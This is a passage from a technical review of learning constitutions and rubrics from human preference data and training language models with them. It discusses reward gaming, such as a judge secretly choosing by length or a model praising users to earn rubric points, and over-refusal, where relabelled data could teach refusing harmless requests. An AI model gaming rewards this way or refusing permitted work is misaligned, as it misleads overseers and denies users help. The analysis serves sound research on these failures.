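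The same format could help with the exceptions in ICAI+ principles, such as the one for users who want brevity. In answer set programming, the exception would override the default in every case, while a language model reading the English version might not apply it. Someone would still have to judge whether the user wants brevity.

### Language models that supply the cases or the features

Language models can take over some of the work that made symbolic systems slow to build. In 2026, for example, Clifford and colleagues and Kingslin and colleagues both used decision trees on preference data. In both cases, a language model turns text into a few simple values, and a symbolic learner finds an explicit rule for combining them. Unlike GenEth, a decision tree trained this way doesn't have to fit every example.

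Anderson and Anderson (2014) report that a decision tree learned from their driving cases covered fewer new cases than GenEth's clauses and was harder to understand. This may not hold for thousands of noisy votes, because applying GenEth's learner to them would first require removing its consistency requirement.

Scoring is the weak point of such combinations. If a language model scored each of the five driving duties correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right in only 59% of cases. Even if every human verdict were perfect, the learner's training data would contain contradictions introduced by the model's errors. People could check the scores for a few dozen cases, but checking becomes expensive for the large datasets that make language models attractive.

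Language models can also write the cases. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses Gemma-4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, to find moral dilemmas in four classic books. For each one, the model writes a formula $P$ for the situation and formulas $D_1$ and $D_2$ for two competing duties. A program called Z3, which determines whether logical formulas can all be true together, then runs three checks:

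- $P$ and $D_1$ can both be true.
- $P$ and $D_2$ can both be true.
- $P$, $D_1$ and $D_2$ cannot all be true.

A dilemma passed if a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates did. The researchers paired each of the 156 with five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and care ethics, to make 780 prompts for training a model in moral argument.

The solver checks only the formulas that the language model wrote. Suppose a captain has promised to sail at dawn but also has a duty to wait for a sick passenger, and the story mentions a second ship leaving at noon. If the model leaves the second ship out of $P$, the formulas still pass and the dilemma appears to have no compromise, so someone would have to read the story to notice the omission.

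These dilemmas are also unsuitable for GenEth in their current form. GenEth requires a judgment of which action is better and a score for how far each action satisfies each duty, while the solver shows only that the duties conflict. Ethicists could add this information, but they may agree least on dilemmas chosen because they leave no compromise.

The published results do not show which kind of extraction is more accurate. GenEth's 88% is agreement with ethicists on 28 questions, most of which it had already learned from, while Clifford and colleagues measured agreement with raters on hundreds of new pairs. A fair experiment would take a few hundred pairs on which several people agree and have people score a small part of them on an agreed list of features. One group would learn clauses from the scored pairs, and another would extract English principles from the same pairs without the scores.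 Both groups would then predict choices on the remaining pairs, which would also need scores so that the clauses could be applied. Researchers should count undecided cases separately from wrong ones, because leaving a hard question to a person is better than getting it wrong.

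## Training models with extracted principles

Developers collect preference data to train better models, and predicting raters' choices is only a step towards that. A list of principles that predicts choices well can still be bad for training, for example if it teaches a model to pad its answers. Developers can use extracted principles in four ways:

- to label or revise training data
- to score responses during reinforcement learning
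- to help a model improve its own drafts, discovering the principles as it goes
- to find and correct bad labels in the preference data

A gain after training doesn't prove that the principles caused it, so a convincing experiment needs three controls. Training directly on the same preference pairs, for instance with DPO, shows whether the principles add anything to the preference data they were extracted from. Training with a hand-written constitution shows whether the developer needed preference data, since someone could write ten sensible rules in an afternoon. Training on labels from a default judge shows how much of the gain comes from imitating a capable model's own preferences.

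### One model for each constitution

Bell and colleagues trained one model on each of the two constitutions that their survey participants compared. The grounded constitution came from raters' written justifications and general statements of values, and the baseline came from Inverse Constitutional AI.

The researchers followed the two stages of constitutional AI, with DPO in place of reinforcement learning. In the first stage, they took 2,000 prompts from ALERT, a collection designed to provoke unsafe answers. An instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, answered each prompt, criticised its answer using one principle drawn at random, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Mistral-7B on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of 4,000 ALERT prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini picked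 the one that better fitted a random principle. It failed to pick one in about 25 cases per constitution, which left nearly 4,000 pairs for DPO.

The two models scored almost the same on standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the grounded model scored 62.4% and the baseline model 62.1%, a difference smaller than the standard error. On BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, they scored 42.3% and 42.7%. In half of BBQ's questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the model should choose the option that says so. Both models chose it only about 8% of the time, while random guessing among the three options would give 33%. The grounded constitution includes a principle about acting "impartially and without bias", but it made no visible difference on BBQ, perhaps because the training prompts were nothing like the test questions.

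On 100 further ALERT prompts, the responses differed much more:

| Theme in the response | Grounded model | Baseline model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Harm reduction or redirection | 75% | 37% |
| Harmless resources and advice | 66% | 39% |
| Appeals to ethics | 42% | 16% |
| Misinformation | 0% | 7% |
| Discriminatory content | 0% | 6% |

The gap in harmful suggestions is 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 37 if the two sets of responses are treated as independent samples. This interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were chosen. There was only one model per constitution, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs or between runs of either extraction method.

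Bell and colleagues coded the responses themselves to avoid exposing survey participants to toxic prompts. They double-coded 32 responses to agree on a list of themes and then coded the rest individually. They do not say whether the coders knew which model had written each response, or report how often the coders agreed.

Blinding matters here because applying the themes takes a lot of judgment. When one prompt asked for a fake news article about Samsung, the baseline model wrote that a rumour about a waterproof phone was false and advised readers to check their sources. The coders marked this as misinformation and as a harmful or violent suggestion. The response is strange, but few people would call it violent. For another prompt, which asked for a false story to ruin a film star's reputation, the paper prints identical responses for both models.

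Even if the gap is real, it probably arose simply because one grounded principle forbids false or harmful information, while nothing in the baseline list mentions harm. The method drew principles at random from a list of ten, so the one about harm would have guided about 200 of the 2,000 revisions and 400 of the 4,000 comparisons. Half of the baseline principles call for more detail, and a judge that applies them to two answers about committing fraud may well pick the one that gives more help with the fraud.

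The baseline constitution may therefore have made its model more harmful, and the grounded one may have done little. A model trained without any constitution would help separate these explanations. That model might also be fairly safe, because the prompt for rewriting answers included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, whichever principle was in use. Bell and colleagues also did not train a model directly on the original preference pairs or on a hand-written constitution. A single hand-written rule against harmful information might have worked as well on these prompts. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a constitution's content can change how a small model behaves, but it doesn't show that extracting the content from data was worthwhile.

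### Labelling more data from a small sample

The developer can also use the principles to label new pairs. Findeis and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, which has separate sets of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each set, they extracted a constitution from 100 pairs, then had GPT-4o-mini use it to label 1,000 new pairs of the same kind. They repeated the process three times. On both sets, the labels based on the constitutions matched the raters' choices more often than the default judge's labels did.

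The constitutions also differed in sensible ways. Every harmlessness constitution included a principle against promoting illegal actions, while the helpfulness ones often concerned a helpful tone and engagement with the user. Neither kind worked well on the other kind of data, as developers should expect, because a fully harmless response to a dangerous request has to be unhelpful. A constitution extracted from a small sample of the wrong kind of data can therefore mislabel ten times as many pairs as the sample contains.

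This test includes the default judge as a control, but it stops at the labels. Findeis and colleagues did not train a model on them. Their experiments on AlpacaEval come closer to comparing extraction with direct training, because they also fine-tuned PairRM, a small reward model, on the same 65 pairs that produced each constitution. The table shows agreement with the raters on 65 other pairs, in percent:

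| Labeller | Ordinary choices | Reversed choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the extracted constitution | 68.5 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o without a constitution | 72.6 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o without a constitution, every answer inverted | 28.0 | 72.3 |
| PairRM before fine-tuning | 64.6 | 35.4 |
| PairRM fine-tuned on the same pairs | 69.2 | 38.5 |

The default judge was the most accurate on the ordinary choices, so a developer who wanted accurate labels would have had no reason to extract principles. On the reversed choices, the constitution was much more accurate than the fine-tuned reward model. Inverting the default judge's answers was more accurate still, and a developer could discover this by checking a few dozen labels.

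The constitution's lead over direct training also shrank with more data. With 324 training pairs, agreement on the reversed choices fell to 61.5% for the constitution and rose to 50% for the reward model. (The paper gives the reward model's earlier figure as 38.5% in one table and 46.6% in another.) Findeis and colleagues accept that a reward model with extensive data might outperform their method. Extraction therefore looks most useful for labelling when the sample is small and the raters' preferences differ from the judge's in a more complex way than a complete reversal.

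Labels of this quality add less information than their number suggests. Suppose a labeller reproduces a rater's choice with probability $a$ and its errors are random. The errors shrink the correlation between the labels and any quality of the responses by a factor of $2a-1$. The number of labels needed to detect a weak correlation grows with the inverse square of its size, so $N$ labels contain about as much information as

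$$N(2a-1)^2$$

choices by the raters. At 65% accuracy, 1,000 new labels are worth about 90 choices, which is fewer than the 100 that produced the constitution in the HH-RLHF test. At 75%, they are worth 250.

The constitution's labels may be better than the formula implies if they differ from the raters' labels mostly where the raters were careless. But they could also be worse, because the constitution's other errors follow a pattern. The same mistaken principle affects every pair to which it applies. A model can average out random errors in its training data, but it will learn a consistent error as if it were a preference.

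### Extracted criteria as a reward

A constitution has to apply to every prompt, so its principles tend to be general. Many researchers now extract a rubric, a set of criteria for judging responses to one prompt. For the bread question, a rubric might include "explains how to test the yeast". A judge checks each response against the criteria, and a weighted sum of its verdicts can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

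In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) produce the criteria by contrasting preferred and rejected responses. Some are hard rules stated in the prompt, such as a word limit, and others are principles about qualities the prompt leaves implicit. They use this collection to train a model that writes rubrics and a reward model that applies them. The reward model, Rubric-RM, beat strong baselines of the same size by 8.4% across several reward-model benchmarks. Model size therefore does not explain the gain, but isolating the effect of the rubrics would also require a baseline trained on the same pairs without them.

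Timing is a difficulty for any method of this kind. A model that sees which response a person preferred can write criteria that fit it perfectly, but nobody knows the preferred response when scoring new ones. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) deals with this by giving the rubric generator only the prompt. The generator $\pi_r$ writes a rubric $r$, a judge $\pi_j$ uses it to choose between two responses, and training rewards both models when the choice $o$ matches the recorded one, $o^\star$:

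$$\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{o = o^\star\}\big], \qquad r \sim \pi_r(x), \quad o \sim \pi_j(x, y_1, y_2, r)$$

This objective rewards any criterion that leads to the right choice, whether or not a rater cared about it. Training the two models together also means the judge could learn, for example, to pick the longer response whenever a rubric mentions clarity. Both models would earn the reward, and someone reading the rubric couldn't tell that the judge was choosing by length. Researchers could check for this by giving the same rubrics to a different judge, or to people, and measuring how far accuracy falls.

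*Auto-Rubric* (2025) avoids that problem by training neither model. It has a language model derive detailed criteria from the preference pairs, then compresses them into a core set that a fixed judge can apply. The compression is meant to remove redundancy, which *CDRRM* (2026) identifies as a common fault in generated rubrics, along with criteria that are too coarse. Redundancy matters more in a reward than in a list for people to read. If a rubric gives one point each for being detailed, thorough, comprehensive and accurate, a long answer with a factual error gets three points and a short correct answer gets one, so reinforcement learning will favour length.

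*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the approach to models that generate images and other media. A verifier checks that each extracted rubric supports the original preference, and a language model then organises the criteria into a general evaluation protocol. During reinforcement learning, the judge compares two outputs and gives the better one a fixed positive reward and the worse one a fixed negative reward. Because the rewards are fixed, the trained model gets no information about how strongly the criteria favour the better output.

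*C2* (2026) includes a version of the direct-training control. Its training data start with 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4 instead of people. For most of these pairs, the method adds one helpful rubric and one misleading rubric, presumably so that the reward model learns when not to rely on a rubric. A baseline reward model learns to reason about the same 5,000 pairs without rubrics, so comparing the two shows whether the rubrics help beyond the choices alone. The comparison is not perfectly even, because adding rubrics brings the main method's training set to more than 14,000 examples.

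With Qwen3-8B as its base model, *C2* reaches an average accuracy of 78.5%, which matches the baseline with rubrics from Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large. Small models can apparently learn to write rubrics as useful as a larger model's, which would reduce the compute the approach needs. The result compares two sources of rubrics, so it doesn't show how using rubrics compares with using none.

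*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) is the most relevant work for the control with hand-written criteria. It starts with human-written rubrics and adds new criteria during reinforcement learning by comparing pairs of responses. Fixed rubrics can become obsolete as a model finds new ways to earn points, such as praising the user's question in every answer, and comparing fresh responses can reveal these habits. Training with the added criteria improved results on AlpacaEval, GPQA and Arena-Hard by up to 8 percentage points over training with the human-written rubrics alone.

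This is good evidence that discovered criteria can improve on those people write in advance. But the figure is the largest gain, and the method adds to the human list without replacing it. The new criteria also come from comparisons made during training, so they may not reflect raters' choices in any existing preference dataset.

### Which criteria models learn

A model can learn some parts of a rubric much faster than others. *Autorubric*, which is unrelated to *Auto-Rubric*, reports an experiment that trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, using criteria that experts wrote. The dataset had 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria each, and a fifth of the prompts were held back for validation. Gemini 3 Flash checked each response against the criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria the response met.

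The number of validation responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the average response became a third shorter. Responses improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, but still failed some about content and facts. The average reward on the training prompts peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined.

The result is unsurprising, since a model with four billion parameters can learn from a score to use fewer headings but can't learn facts it is missing. Participants in Bell and colleagues' survey mentioned factual accuracy more than anything else when explaining their choice of constitution, so the principles people value most may be among the hardest to train.

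*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats crafting and evaluating constitutions as parts of one problem. Any such evaluation needs to measure separately how well each principle matches people's choices and how well a model follows it after training. Reconstruction accuracy measures only the first. A developer who selects principles by that measure could end up with a constitution that describes raters well but has little effect on the model where it matters.

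### Principles a model discovers while improving itself

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025), in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, combine discovery and training. Their method looks for principles that would help a model turn its own draft into a response people prefer, and trains the model to use them. A simplified version of the idea treats the principle $z$ as a hidden step between the draft $y_0$ and the preferred response $y^\star$:

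$$p(y^\star \mid x, y_0) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x, y_0)\; p(y^\star \mid x, y_0, z)$$

Suppose the draft is "Your yeast was probably dead" and the preferred response adds a way to test the yeast. The preferred response is much more likely given the principle "give the user a way to check the diagnosis" than given "be polite", so the first principle gets more weight as an explanation of the improvement.

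The training method is a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current model to estimate which principles best explain the improvements. The maximisation step trains the model to propose those principles and use them to revise its drafts. There are too many possible sentences to add up all their probabilities, so the method samples principles instead. It also restricts the estimates, which leads to a condensed set of the most effective principles.

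After several rounds of training, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters improved their win rate on AlpacaEval by 8% to 10% and their score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, by an average of 0.3. Their win rate for following principles on IFEval, a set of prompts with precise instructions, rose by 19% to 23%. Ramji and colleagues also clustered the principles into shorter constitutions that people could read, without reducing the models' performance.

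The gains could come from something other than the principles. The model practises revising its drafts towards preferred responses, which could help even if the principles were meaningless. To isolate the principles' effect, researchers could train one copy of the model to go straight from draft to preferred response, and another to make the same revisions using a fixed, hand-written list of principles. The measure of principle-following also favours a model that has practised stating and following principles.

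The discovered principles also share a weakness with those from Inverse Constitutional AI. A principle can score well by predicting the preferred response, even if it isn't the reason anyone preferred it.

### Correcting the preference data

Developers can also use the extracted principles to correct the preference data, then train with their usual method. Movva and colleagues found that the strongest preference in Chatbot Arena data was against refusals. They used this finding to identify harmful examples, relabelled them, and trained on the corrected data. This improved safety on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

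Of the four uses, this one has the most natural control, because the reward model trained on the original labels has already learned directly from the same pairs. How much the discovered feature contributed remains uncertain. A developer who already suspected a problem could search the data for phrases such as "I can't help with that", or ask a language model to flag dangerous requests. The feature's advantage is that it can reveal a problem nobody had thought to look for, but comparing it only with uncorrected data doesn't measure that advantage.

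The refusal feature is active in 16% of Chatbot Arena's pairs, and many users who voted against a refusal had probably made an innocent request. If a developer corrected the data by reversing all the votes against refusals, the reward model might learn to favour refusing someone who asks how to kill a process on their computer. The safety score would probably still rise, so the developer should also measure how the model treats harmless requests that sound dangerous.

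Relabelling also deliberately gives up faithfulness to the original labels. The users did prefer the unsafe responses, and the developer overruled them. That is easy to defend for safety, but relabelling for a feature such as informality or political neutrality would replace the raters' tastes with the developer's. Anyone who publishes a corrected dataset should disclose which labels they changed and why.

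### How training amplifies a bias

A captured bias can become stronger at two points. The first is when a judge uses the extracted principles to label responses. In the PRISM data, Findeis and colleagues found that the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of pairs and matched the rater's choice in 58% of those. Raters favoured long responses only slightly, but a judge that follows this principle will label the longer response as better almost every time.

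Training can then magnify whatever is in the labels. Suppose a model writes long and short responses equally often, and a share $p$ of the labels favours the long one. The formulas for the Bradley-Terry model and for DPO's ideal outcome together give

$$\frac{\pi(\text{long})}{\pi(\text{short})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the trained model reproduces the labels. It writes long responses 58% of the time if it learns from the raters' choices, and 95% of the time if it learns from a judge that follows the principle in 95% of pairs. Bell and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, which raises the odds to the tenth power. The model would then write long responses 96% of the time if it learned from the raters' choices, and practically 100% of the time if it learned from the judge's labels. These figures assume complete training on a single difference, and real training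 usually stops well short of that. Still, the calculation shows that training directly on the raters' choices amplifies biases too, and that labels from a principle start the process from a much more extreme position.

Such principles do end up in finished constitutions. On ordinary AlpacaEval data, Findeis and colleagues got a principle favouring verbose or redundant responses in three of six runs. Some biases would also depend on the data source. "Select the response that presents a definitive stance without nuance" matched 57% of the choices it applied to on Chatbot Arena but only 49% on PRISM. It applied to 11% of Chatbot Arena's pairs, which would narrowly pass the default coverage threshold, and a model trained on the resulting constitution could become overconfident.

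Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature that merely correlates with people's choices, so whether raters consciously used a principle makes no difference to training.

### How far editing helps

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge the risk of amplification and argue that people can reduce it by inspecting and editing the principles. They suggest either relabelling the data with an edited constitution or removing or rebalancing the pairs that support the unwanted principle. They leave testing both remedies to future work.

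Deleting a principle may achieve little, even if no overlapping principle remains on the list. The judge still has to decide the affected pairs somehow, and language models often favour longer responses themselves. Findeis and colleagues cite research in which language models gave length more weight than people did. Deleting the principle about length could therefore replace the raters' bias with the judge's own stronger bias, which isn't on the list.

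Replacing it with "select the more concise response" gives the judge an explicit instruction, but can also lead it to penalise answers that need to be long. A developer can check an edit before any training by measuring how often the new labels favour the longer response. In the PRISM example, raters chose the longer response 58% of the time. If 80% of the labels from the edited constitution favour it, the edit has failed, and if only 20% do, the edit has gone too far. The same check works for any quality that a program or a reliable judge can measure, such as the use of lists or the number of refusals.

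Numerical features allow finer control than sentences. On the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues learned feature weights for each rater from a few examples, which improved predictions of the same rater's other choices. They note that a developer can limit this personalization to selected features. A user could then get paragraphs instead of bullet points without the model also learning to repeat the user's political views.

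Editing can also add something the data never contained. Someone could extend Bell and colleagues' experiment by adding to the baseline constitution one sentence about avoiding harm, training a third model in the same way, and having coders compare all three models without knowing which is which. If the third model's rate of harmful suggestions was around 11%, compared with the baseline model's 37%, the added sentence would account for nearly all of the difference between the two original models.
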